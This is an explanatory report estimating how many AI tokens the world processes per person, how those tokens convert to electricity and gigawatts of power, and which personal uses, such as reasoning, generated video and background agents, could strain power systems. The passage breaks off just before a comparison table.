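# AI Inference Demand per Person and the Limits of Electricity Supply

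## The units: tokens, watt-hours and gigawatts

AI inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as a chat answer, a summary of search results or a change to software. Each run uses electricity in a data centre. Inference demand per person is the amount of this output that people, firms and software agents want, averaged over a stated population. It is usually measured in tokens, fragments of text about three-quarters of an English word long. Use is very uneven, which raises the question of whether the power system could meet demand if everyone used AI as heavily as today's heaviest users.

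The heaviest users consume far more tokens than the rest. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, or more than 20 million tokens per employee per day. Estimating what such use would mean for a power grid requires converting tokens to energy, and then one person's energy use to the power that a whole population would draw. The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to make mistakes with the units.

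### Tokens, and what it takes to handle one

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, typically three or four characters each. Other data, such as images, can become tokens too. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of tokens through the model to set its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes training as a one-time burst that may take tens of gigawatt-hours over weeks or months. Inference uses a fraction of a watt-hour per query, but continues for as long as people use the model. The paper puts training at 30–40% of AI electricity use, a share that was falling as inference grew. Estimates based on tokens per person cover only inference, so electricity for training must be added.

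A model handles each request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. For each token, it stores intermediate results called "keys and values" in the KV cache, because it will need them to process later tokens. In the second stage, decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, using the cache for each new token and adding that token's keys and values to it.

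Output tokens take more machine time than input tokens because decoding uses the chips inefficiently. The hardware has to read the model's weights from memory again at every decoding step, whereas prefill reads them once for the whole input. In Kimi K2.6, the open model that Epoch AI used as its test case, the weights come to 500 gigabytes. Operators reduce the machine time per user by serving many users in one batch, so that they share each reading of the weights. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out per request, prefill takes about 1 millisecond per user, while decode takes 868 milliseconds for the batch plus half a millisecond per user. An output token therefore needs about twelve times as much machine time as an input token with 870 users in the batch, and more than seventy times as much with 100 users. Machine time is only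 a rough guide to energy, and real services overlap the two stages, which narrows the gap.

The KV cache can also be reused between requests. This helps with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many model calls and tool uses after one instruction. Each call sends the model nearly the same context as the previous one, with a little added. If the operator has kept the KV cache from the previous call, the model can skip prefill for everything except the new part. The reused input tokens are called cached tokens. They take little computation, but the hardware still has to hold the cache and read it during decoding.

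*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI energy use, lists per-token factors from the analyst Simon Couch: 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million fresh input tokens and 39 per million cached tokens. (A 1,950-watt electric heater uses 1,950 watt-hours in one hour.) Couch derived these factors from other estimates and did not measure them, but they are good enough to show why the mix of tokens matters. A model call might have 25,000 input tokens, 80% of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens, the proportions Epoch AI assumes for software engineers. The output takes 1.95 watt-hours, the 5,000 fresh input tokens another 1.95, and the 20,000 cached tokens 0.78. The call uses a total of 4.7 watt-hours for 26,000 tokens, or about 0.00018 watt-hours per token.

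This average over a real mix of tokens is called the blended energy per token. Multiplying all 26,000 tokens by the factor for output would overstate the energy elevenfold. The energy used by cached tokens is the least certain part, because no provider discloses it. Another analyst in Bahi's database, Zeke Hausfather, varied the energy per cached token between 1% and 25% of that for fresh input, and over that range the same call would use between 4.0 and 5.9 watt-hours.

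The elevenfold error is easy to make because company totals mostly appear to count tokens processed, both input and output, whereas many energy estimates are per output token. The work needed for each output token also varies with the length of the input. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens per second if each request carried 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each carried 128,000. The number of tokens processed falls much less, from about 180 billion per second to 65 billion. Epoch AI treated every request as a single turn with nothing cached from earlier calls, so it probably overstates the drop in output for agents.

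### Energy, power and capacity

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which something uses it. In *Sustainable Energy without the hot air*, David MacKay (2009) compared energy to a volume of water and power to the flow from a tap. His example was a toaster, which draws one kilowatt of power while it is on. It uses one kilowatt-hour of energy in an hour and 24 in a day. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses power a million times as fast. If it runs for all 8,760 hours of a year, it uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours.

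Forecasts for 2030 usually give data-centre electricity in terawatt-hours a year, while developers announce their sites in gigawatts. The gigawatts are normally the most a site could draw, and the average can be much lower. MacKay gives an example from electricity supply, where 33 gigawatts of offshore wind that the British government had agreed to permit would deliver 10 gigawatts on average. Data centres run more steadily than wind farms, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) warns that their peak load is often uncertain. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need. For example, a site with a one-gigawatt connection and an average draw of 0.7 gigawatts would use 6.1 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 8.76 if it drew the full gigawatt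 all year.

A data centre's average power draw determines how much electricity power plants must generate for it over the year, but the plants and the lines that serve it must also be able to meet its peak draw. MacKay (2010) stressed in *Sustainable Energy* that supply and demand must match in every minute of the year.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* lists cooling, backup power supplies and lighting among the loads in a data center other than servers. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. The values Bahi collected run from 1.09, Google's average, to 1.27, an assumed figure for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At the median of 1.13, each watt-hour used by a server adds about 1.13 watt-hours at the facility's meter.

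Operators keep spare machines running for busy hours and breakdowns, and these machines draw power while serving nobody. A narrow measurement leaves this power out, and PUE does not capture it because it counts as power used by computing equipment. A data center can therefore have a low PUE and a lot of idle hardware, so an estimate of energy per token has to include the idle power separately.

### From one person to a power grid

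Counting per person is also MacKay's method. He wanted to know whether Britain could live on its own renewable energy, but the debate was full of enormous numbers that nobody could compare. He therefore converted every use and every source into kilowatt-hours per day per person, then put consumption in one stack and conceivable production in another so that readers could see which was taller. Dividing by population also makes countries comparable. Denmark got 10 terawatt-hours a year from burning waste and the UK got 7, which comes to 5 kilowatt-hours a day per person in Denmark and 0.3 in the UK. MacKay rounded freely and ignored differences of 5% because he was interested in factors of 2 and 10. The same approach suits estimates of AI use because they are rough.

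Litowitz and colleagues carry this accounting over to AI, with tokens per person per day in the place of kilowatt-hours. The link back to electricity is a single line:

average power (watts) = people × tokens per person per day × watt-hours per token ÷ 24

The first three terms give the watt-hours that the whole population uses in a day, and dividing by 24 hours converts this to watts. Bahi's rule is that a person whose AI use takes 24 watt-hours a day draws one watt on average, so a billion such people draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor. Together they use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year. One watt per person is very little, about twice MacKay's figure of half a watt for a phone charger left in its socket.

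The coding example used a blended figure of 0.00018 watt-hours per token. If we treat that as the energy measured at the facility's meter, 24 watt-hours a day is enough for about 130,000 tokens. A million tokens a day would take 180 watt-hours. If a billion people each used that many, they would draw 7.5 gigawatts on average.

Data centres of all kinds, most of them still doing other work besides AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 according to the IEA, an average draw of 55 gigawatts. World electricity consumption that year was 31,779 terawatt-hours, according to Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues (2026) in *Global Electricity Review 2026*, a report from the energy think tank Ember. That is 3.9 megawatt-hours per person a year, or nearly 11 kilowatt-hours a day, of which data centres account for about 160 watt-hours.

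The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) gives a lower world total for the same year, 28,600 terawatt-hours. Ember's figure is almost equal to world generation, so it probably includes losses on the wires that the IEA leaves out. Data centres make up 1.5% of Ember's total and 1.7% of the IEA's, a difference that hardly matters here.

The identity is true by definition, so a wrong answer can only come from wrong inputs, whose errors multiply. If the token count and the energy per token could each be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of nine. The inputs must also refer to the same people and the same machines. Litowitz and colleagues, for instance, divide American AI electricity by the world's population, which they note gives a lower bound on what is available per person.

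They then use the identity in reverse. They calculate that the electricity AI used in 2024 could have produced about 44,500 tokens per person per day, whereas they estimate actual use in the middle of that year at about 125. They infer from this gap that AI was limited by a lack of installed hardware rather than a lack of energy. But the calculation counts only electricity that AI hardware had already used, so a lack of hardware cannot explain the gap. Training, at 30–40% of the total, cannot explain a gap of more than three-hundredfold either. It is more likely that the token count was far too low, or that much of the power went to work that isn't measured in tokens.

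### Demand and consumption

The same identity applies to the tokens people want and the tokens they get, which can differ widely. Consumption is the number of tokens operators serve, while demand is the number users would buy at a given price, so a demand figure means little without a price. The two are equal when there is spare capacity. When capacity is short, operators raise prices or ration access. The hardware then limits the number of tokens served, which understates demand at the old price.

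In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that demand at current prices was probably growing faster than the capacity to serve it. As evidence, it noted that the AI developer Anthropic had reduced users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at quieter times. Consumption figures do not include the requests that users give up on after reaching their quotas.

Consumption can also exceed what people would pay for. Epoch AI thinks Google is likely the largest producer of tokens because of the summaries on its search pages. Searchers pay nothing for these summaries, and many never asked for them. The tokens in them use electricity, so they belong in an estimate of load, but they are weak evidence of what the same people would buy at a price that covered the cost. Spending limits can also differ from demand. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a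 day, but an engineer may use much less or want more.

The distinction matters most if electricity is the binding constraint on AI, meaning that more electricity would raise the number of tokens served but more of any other input would not. Bahi assumes that electricity already limits how fast AI can spread. If it does, token consumption grows with the power supply, and a forecaster who predicts demand by extending the consumption curve will wrongly conclude that supply is keeping up.

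## How many tokens the world processes per person today

Nobody counts the world's tokens, so any estimate of average use must start from what AI companies choose to disclose. Google's figures are the most useful because it has published a total for all its products several times since 2024. In *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) found no comparable series from another large provider.

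### Google's series

Google processed more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that, according to *I/O 2026*, a keynote by its chief executive (Pichai, 2026). The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives totals for two dates in between. The last column of the table divides each total by today's world population of 8.3 billion.

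| Date | Google's tokens per month | Per person in the world per day |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 9.7 trillion | 39 |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 1,900 |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | 3,900 |
| October 2025 (announced) | 1.3 quadrillion | 5,200 |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 12,900 |

Since May 2026, Google has updated only the token counts for its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software calls its models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. That is 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, slightly more than the total Google announced for all its products in October 2025. In May 2026 the APIs processed 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of Google's total, assuming that the total includes API traffic, as Pichai's description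 suggests. If Google's other traffic has merely held steady since then, the total is now about 3.8 quadrillion tokens a month.

### Adding up the world

Other providers disclose less. Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who keeps a running tally of AI output, lists a total for China. *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts* (Kindig, 2026), an article by an investor, gives a figure for Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. *State of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives the traffic on OpenAI's API, which excludes ChatGPT. Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* quotes a Microsoft figure that covers only Foundry, the company's service for developers.

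| Provider | Date | Tokens per day | Per person in the world per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, all providers | March 2026 | 140 trillion | 16,900 |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 107 trillion | 12,900 |
| Fireworks AI | July 2026 | 40 trillion | 4,800 |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1,000 |
| Microsoft, Foundry only | March 2025 | 1.7 trillion | 200 |

These add up to about 300 trillion tokens a day, or 36,000 per person. The true average must be higher, because the sum omits ChatGPT and Anthropic's direct sales, and the figures for OpenAI and Microsoft are old. The sum also omits OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to dozens of providers, to avoid counting some tokens twice. According to Kindig, OpenRouter handled 25 trillion tokens a week in May 2026. That is about 1% of the world total, but much of what researchers know about the make-up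 of token traffic comes from OpenRouter's records.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the world processes 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. Over 90 days, that averages about 444 trillion tokens a day, or about 54,000 per person.

Exponential View has since published a higher number. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of the firm's 2026 report, gives more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier. That would be 120,000 tokens per person per day. At fourteenfold annual growth, the total would rise from the earlier estimate to this one in less than four months, so the two agree if the 40 quadrillion refers to the first quarter of 2026.

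Other estimates are lower. Kindig puts the world total at 11 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2026, or about 45,000 per person per day, but doesn't show her calculation. Goldman Sachs expects 120 quadrillion a month by 2030, 24 times the 2026 level, which implies only 5 quadrillion a month in 2026. Google and China together already processed 7.4 quadrillion a month in the spring, so the bank must be counting a narrower set of uses or have started from too low a base. Excluding Goldman's figure, average use in mid-2026 was probably between 45,000 and 120,000 tokens per person per day, and it will have risen since.

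### The comparison with 2024

Litowitz and colleagues estimated 125 tokens per person per day for mid-2024. An average of 54,000 less than two years later would be more than 400 times as high.

Differing definitions can explain part of this increase. Litowitz and colleagues got 125 by assuming a round trillion tokens a day for the world, based on figures that count different things. OpenAI's statement in February 2024 that it generated about 100 billion words a day covers only output. Google's 980 trillion tokens a month covers everything its models processed, and dates from a year after the period of the estimate. If the 125 tokens were all output and models processed eight input tokens for each output token, the ratio Epoch AI assumes for Google, the comparable figure for mid-2024 would be about 1,100 tokens processed, and the increase would still be nearly fiftyfold. Growth on that scale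 is believable, since Google's total grew 330-fold between spring 2024 and May 2026.

The disclosures from 2024 also suggest that the estimate of 125 tokens per person per day was not wildly wrong. Google's 9.7 trillion tokens a month came to 39 per person per day. OpenAI's 100 billion words a day added 16 output tokens per person, or about 140 tokens in total if there were eight input tokens for each output token. The two companies together therefore processed roughly 180 tokens per person per day, so the estimate could easily be a few times too low, but it is very unlikely to be 300 times too low. The gap that Litowitz and colleagues found between the tokens processed in 2024 and the electricity AI used that year therefore probably comes mostly from electricity used for work that nobody counted in tokens.

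### What the totals include

Google reports tokens "processed", which Epoch AI and Thompson both take to mean input as well as output. A total of 54,000 tokens processed per person includes 6,000 tokens of output at Epoch AI's ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, or 13,500 at the three-to-one ratio Thompson uses when a company gives only a total. Thompson estimates that people speak and write the equivalent of 176 trillion tokens a day. If the world processes 30 quadrillion tokens a month, AI models generate more than that at three to one (250 trillion a day) but less at eight to one (111 trillion).

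Input counts may include the cached tokens that agents resend with each call. An agent that calls a model 50 times with 25,000 tokens of context each time could add 1.25 million input tokens, although most of them take little energy to process. Google does not say in its announcements whether its total includes cached tokens, but providers bill for them at a reduced price, so a count based on billing records would include them. As agents account for more traffic, cached tokens could raise token totals much faster than electricity use.

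Output includes hidden reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, though the answer the user sees may be no longer. Unlike cached input, hidden reasoning has to be generated in full, and each token takes as much energy as any other output token.

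The total probably includes images too, but those that Google's models generate are a small part of it. *从流量经济学到token经济学* (2025), an unsigned Chinese blog post on token economics, cites a figure of 1,300 tokens per image from Google's developer site. By May 2026, people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models. At 1,300 tokens each, all of them come to 65 trillion tokens, or 2% of one month's total. Video is harder to estimate because Google does not report it separately, and models also read images and video that users upload.

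Google's own staff account for some of the volume. Pichai said the company's internal AI developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. That was about 3% of the total, but it had been doubling every few weeks.

### Tokens nobody asked for

Google's search summaries are the strongest reason not to treat total tokens processed as a measure of demand. If a model processes 5,000 tokens of web pages to produce a 100-token summary that the user skips, the total still rises by 5,100. AI Overviews, the feature that produces these summaries, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026.

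Some users clearly value AI in search. AI Mode, which people had to choose to use, had more than a billion monthly users. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Overviews and AI Mode both lead people to search more. This is evidence of demand, but only for a free service. By July, Google had merged the two features into a single search experience, which is making it harder to tell wanted summaries from unwanted ones.

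About 70% of Google's May total remains after API traffic and internal developer tools are subtracted. This share covers all of Google's own products, including search, the Gemini app and document tools, and comes to 9,200 tokens per person per day. Even if users had wanted none of these tokens, removing them would cut a world average of 54,000 by about a sixth. Other companies also add AI features that users didn't ask for, but Google's is probably the largest case.

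Businesses can also use more tokens than they need. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) describes technology companies that rank employees by how many tokens they consume and reward the heaviest users, partly to win over developers who distrust AI. Some of those tokens are useful, but employees who want to rank higher have a reason to use more than their jobs require. The company pays for all of the tokens, so they all appear as demand in sales figures.

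### Computing effort or use

Pichai calls tokens a "great proxy" for how widely people are adopting AI. The Decoder objected in October 2025 that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort, because reasoning models do far more work per request, and does not directly show how much people use AI or benefit from it.

The Decoder was probably right about the middle of 2025. Google's token total doubled between May and June, and no plausible rise in users or requests could have done that in a month. But over the year from May 2025 to May 2026, requests in the Gemini app seem to have kept pace with tokens. Google's total grew 6.7-fold, while daily requests in the app grew more than sevenfold and its monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million. The app is only one product, and its requests may have come to need more or less computation. Still, if extra computation per request had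 driven most of the growth, requests would probably have grown much more slowly than tokens.

Exponential View's data support the same conclusion. According to Business Engineer, total tokens worldwide grew about 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, while the output that users receive, excluding hidden reasoning, grew about 30-fold. Input and reasoning grew faster than visible output, but not by enough to account for most of the rise. Longer answers are not necessarily more useful, however, and Exponential View itself regards tokens as a billing metric and not yet a proper unit of value.

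Computing effort is the right thing to measure when estimating electricity, so The Decoder's objection matters less here than in a study of AI's benefits. But a token count measures effort only loosely. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body concerned with the cost of computing, notes that a token from a small classifier is a different product from one that a reasoning model generates with a long context. The two also take very different amounts of energy, and according to Epoch AI, nobody outside the companies knows whether small or large models account for most of the growth.

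### Whether growth was slowing

Tunguz raised the possibility of a slowdown on 10 October 2025, just after Google announced a monthly volume of 1.3 quadrillion tokens. He calculated that this volume had grown by 250 trillion tokens a month between May and July, but by only 107 trillion a month after that. The Decoder drew the same conclusion.

The dates were less certain than the calculation implied. In the announcement, which Thompson quotes, Pichai said that Google had reached 1.3 quadrillion "this summer", so the increase may have taken two months rather than three, which would mean Google was adding 160 trillion a month. Absolute growth was higher in the later data than in the period Tunguz had taken as the peak. From October 2025 to May 2026, Google added an average of about 270 trillion a month. Even counting from August, the average is 210 trillion.

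Google's growth rate has slowed a lot, however. Its total rose about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and less than sevenfold in the year after. API traffic shows the same pattern. Tunguz (2026), in *Google's 52x AI Growth*, found a 52-fold rise over the year to the end of 2025, but the rise over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was about 4.6-fold. The world total has been growing faster than Google's, with a fourteenfold rise on Exponential View's figures.

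Growth in consumption can slow because supply is limited, even if demand has not weakened. In 2025, Tunguz's explanations for slower growth included a shortage of data centres and limits on free users. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was still "supply constrained". Rijo reports that in October Google removed two of its three Gemini models from free accounts without giving a reason.

### The average and the typical person

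None of these averages describes a typical person's use. The median person worldwide may well use no tokens on a given day, because AI Overviews reaches only about 30% of the world's population in a month and few other AI products have disclosed an audience as large.

A small number of organisations and individuals use far more tokens than average. In July 2026, nearly 500 Google cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. Pichai put the use of "top companies" at about a trillion a day. A single company at that level adds 120 tokens a day to the world average per person, as much as the entire world's use in the mid-2024 estimate. Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, as much as 370,000 people would use at the average of 54,000 a day. If ten million people, about 0.1% of the population, used AI as heavily as Meta's employees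 do, at 20 million tokens a day each, they would account for 24,000 of the 54,000 tokens.

Much of the token volume cannot be attributed to any one person. When a bank runs an agent over its loan files, the tokens count towards the world average, even though no individual customer or employee asked for them.

The average is still the right number for calculating today's load, because power stations have to supply the total however unevenly people use it. At 0.00018 watt-hours per token, the figure from the coding example, 54,000 tokens per person per day would take 3.4 gigawatts worldwide, and 120,000 would take 7.5 gigawatts. But the average is a poor guide to future demand, because so many people use almost nothing that it could rise a long way without the heaviest users increasing their use.

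## How much AI output one consumer can use

How far average use can rise depends partly on whether one person's use has a limit. For text that somebody reads, reading speed sets the limit. An adult reads about 250 words a minute, or 15,000 an hour. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 20,000 tokens an hour, or 320,000 in a waking day of 16 hours. Few people would spend even one hour a day reading a chatbot's answers, so 20,000 tokens a day is a generous limit for ordinary chat.

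### Chat is far below the reading limit

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), but the message counts are older. Panto, a software company that compiles OpenAI's statistics, cites 2.5 billion messages a day from roughly 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or about 3.6 messages a day per user. Samaa TV reported more than three billion a day in August 2025, which would be about 4.3 per user with the same number of users. OpenAI has not published an official figure newer than the 2.5 billion, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*.

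Assuming an average answer of 400 tokens (300 words), four messages a day produce 1,600 tokens, which take five minutes to read. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. At that rate, reading the answers would still take only seven minutes. Many people also use Google's Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users, but using a second assistant just as much would only double the reading time.

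Chat therefore accounts for little of the recent growth in tokens. ChatGPT's weekly users increased 1.7-fold between mid-2025 and September 2026, whereas Exponential View's world token total rose fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026. Growth in users also has a hard limit, since ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users already equal a seventh of the world's population.

People read very little of what models now generate. The world's output in mid-2026 was between 111 and 250 trillion tokens a day, depending on the ratio of input to output. If that output were divided equally among everyone on Earth, each person would need 40 to 90 minutes a day to read their share. At 1,600 tokens per user, ChatGPT's answers come to about two trillion tokens a day, or 1–2% of the total.

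### Two comparisons from the IEA

The IEA calculated that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Older estimates of the energy used per query would imply a much higher total. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query in 2024, nearly ten times the figure for a Google search, and 0.24–0.3 watt-hours for the median text query in newer measurements. At 0.3 watt-hours each, 4 terawatt-hours would cover 13 trillion queries a year, or more than four a day for every person in the world.

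The comparison applies only to simple queries. By Couch's energy factors, a 100-token search summary drawn from 5,000 tokens of web pages uses about seven times as much electricity as a simple query. At that rate, all 13 trillion would use nearly 30 terawatt-hours, or 6% of the electricity data centres use. Google probably uses smaller models than the ones Couch had in mind, so the real figure should be lower.

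The other comparison is with reading. Kauf (2026) states in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a slide presentation for the IEA, that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. She does not show the calculation, but the claim can be checked roughly. If data centres used all 485 terawatt-hours they consume in a year to generate 400-token answers at 0.24 watt-hours each, six billion adults would each get about 370,000 tokens a day, slightly more than they could read in 16 hours. At 0.3 watt-hours per answer, they would each get 295,000, slightly less than they could read in that time. Couch's higher energy figure for output tokens gives 114,000, or almost six hours of reading. Whether the claim is literally true depends on which figure is right, but on any of them the electricity could generate far more text than people would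 want to read.

Kauf infers that the growth the IEA projects must come from other uses, such as agents. That follows if the projections are right, but they could be too high.

### Reasoning and long documents

When a model's reasoning is hidden, a person's attention still limits how many questions they ask, but not how much computation the model does for each one. The Decoder reported a seventeenfold increase in token use for one Google model. With that increase, four short answers a day would take 27,000 generated tokens, more than the user could read in an hour.

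The clearest evidence of uptake comes from business customers. Panto cites OpenAI data in which the average worker sent 30% more messages over a year, while reasoning tokens per organisation rose about 320-fold. Reasoning token use probably started very low, and some of it may have come from automated requests. Consumers also get reasoning models, but there is no comparable figure for them.

Long documents can multiply the input in the same way. If someone uploads a 100-page report of 50,000 words, or about 67,000 tokens, and asks ten questions about it, the model needs the whole report in context for each answer. This adds 670,000 input tokens, twice what a person could read in a day, while the answers take 12 minutes to read. Based on Couch's factors, caching cuts the energy for handling the report by about four-fifths if the operator keeps the cache between questions.

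A long conversation has a similar effect even without a document. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the twentieth turn sends 9,500 tokens of earlier conversation back to the model. Over the twenty turns, the model processes 95,000 tokens of history, although the whole conversation is only 10,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the history.

Long documents are probably less common in personal use than at work. According to Elfsight, a software vendor, 73% of consumer ChatGPT use is outside work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people mostly ask for information or clarification outside work, whereas at work they are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. These data sort messages by purpose, not length, so they don't show how often consumers upload long files.

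### Voice

Voice only slightly raises the limit on how much AI output one person can use. People speak at around 150 words a minute, which is slower than they read, so an hour of listening comes to 12,000 tokens of text. A model that processes sound directly may need more tokens per second, but even ten times as many would be 120,000 an hour. Voice can also add hours of use when people can't read, such as while driving or cooking.

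A device that listens all day, by contrast, would produce input whether or not its owner was paying attention. Meta planned to put Muse, its personal agent, on its smart glasses in November 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that owners already liked the glasses for music, calls and help with hearing. This shows that people will wear such a device, but not that they want a model to process everything they hear.

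### Generated video

Watching video takes attention just as reading does, but a minute of video can take far more computation to generate than a minute of text. The IEA lists video generation among the tasks that can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. If a video used a thousand times as much, generating one for every thousand text queries would double the electricity used. People can also generate ten versions of a clip and watch only one to the end.

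The energy that AI-generated video uses per viewer depends on how many people watch each video. If a query produces a ten-second clip and takes 100 times the energy of a text query, an hour of clips made for a single viewer would take as much energy as 36,000 text queries. At 0.3 watt-hours each, that is nearly 11 kilowatt-hours, about the world's average daily electricity use per person. If a thousand people watch the same clips, each viewer's share falls to 36 text queries. A feed of AI-generated videos would therefore be a modest load if many people watched each video, as on today's social media, but an enormous one if every video were made for a single viewer.

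Personal video would also be expensive. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an hour of it would cost about a dollar. Zuckerberg put Meta's revenue from an average American user at several hundred dollars a year, so the electricity for an hour a day could use up all of that revenue and leave nothing for chips. Personal video on that scale would require much less energy per clip, or viewers willing to pay.

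Evidence of uptake is limited. OpenAI found that multimedia was the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT in the second quarter of 2026, accounting for 7.8% of messages overall and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. But the category includes making, analysing and finding media of all kinds, and OpenAI links its growth to the release of a new image model. Images take much less energy than video, so the 7.8% figure is a poor guide to video demand.

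### Assistants that run in the background

The ceiling applies least to an assistant that works while its owner is asleep. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on 8 September, describes Muse as an agent that acts proactively to help people meet their goals. Three weeks later, OpenAI launched Dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, which use electricity that token counts do not reflect.

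More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). About a quarter of them use it on a given day, Zuckerberg said on the earnings call translated in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Around the start of October, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that more than three million people prompted the agent at least once a week and more than four million used it in some way. Perhaps a million people a week were therefore using Muse without prompting it.

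A shortage of computing capacity already seems to be limiting these products. Zuckerberg said that Muse uses a great deal of computation, that he expects its efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, and that Meta is building capacity for over a billion users. Growing from 10 million accounts to a billion would multiply Muse's computation a hundredfold, so even with a tenfold efficiency improvement it would need ten times as much as now. OpenAI limits each user to one Dot. In a first-hand review, *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) got the impression that the company was mainly trying to avoid running out of servers. OpenAI also offers Dots only on some paid plans.

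Human attention still limits AI use to some extent. Dots ask for approval before taking sensitive actions, and somebody has to want the flight or the shoes that an agent finds. More than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, and Meta intends to earn commission on what they buy. That gives Meta a reason to pay for computation that leads to purchases, but little reason to check the price of a sofa every minute. Ordinary software could do most of the checking and call a model only when the price changes. But Zuckerberg wants billions of Muse agents to work with one another. No human would read the messages between them, so how many they sent would depend on whether the computation was worth its cost.

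Most consumers have not yet adopted anything of this kind. 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two existing agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, have more than 35 million weekly users combined. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's total, and many of those people use the products for their jobs.

### Rich and poor countries

In mid-2025, Americans sent 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT messages that Panto cites. That was about one message a day per resident, compared with 0.28 in the rest of the world. If every country had reached the American rate, the world total would have been about three times as high. Some smaller countries may use ChatGPT more per person than the United States, so the gap between the world average and the heaviest-using countries could be wider.

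OpenAI reports that the fastest relative growth since July 2023 has been in Africa, Asia and countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. OpenAI concludes that the gap in adoption is closing. Relative growth is weak evidence for this, because a country that goes from 1 user per thousand people to 20 has grown twentyfold but has fallen further behind one that went from 100 to 300. OpenAI also publishes changes in countries' ranking by messages per person, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the countries are.

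ChatGPT's figures also leave out China, where the service does not operate. Chinese providers processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, or 100,000 per person in China. Much of that was business use, and some of it served customers abroad, but it shows that a country can process tokens at a high rate even if its incomes are lower than America's.

Simple chat would add little to electricity demand even if everyone used it as much as ChatGPT's weekly users did in 2025. At their rate of 3.6 messages a day, 8.3 billion people would send 30 billion messages daily. At 0.3 watt-hours each, those messages would use 3.3 terawatt-hours a year, less than the IEA's limit for replacing search.

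Access to background assistants is much more unequal, because Muse has launched in only two countries. About 0.65% of people in those countries use it on a given day. The same share of the world's population would be 54 million people, more than twenty times as many as use it now.

### Which uses could affect a power system

Data centres use about 160 watt-hours a day for each person in the world, enough for about 530 simple text queries at 0.3 watt-hours each. The table compares this with several kinds of personal use, assuming that a background task takes 100 times the energy of a simple query (the bottom of the IEA's range) and that reasoning multiplies the energy of an answer by 17.

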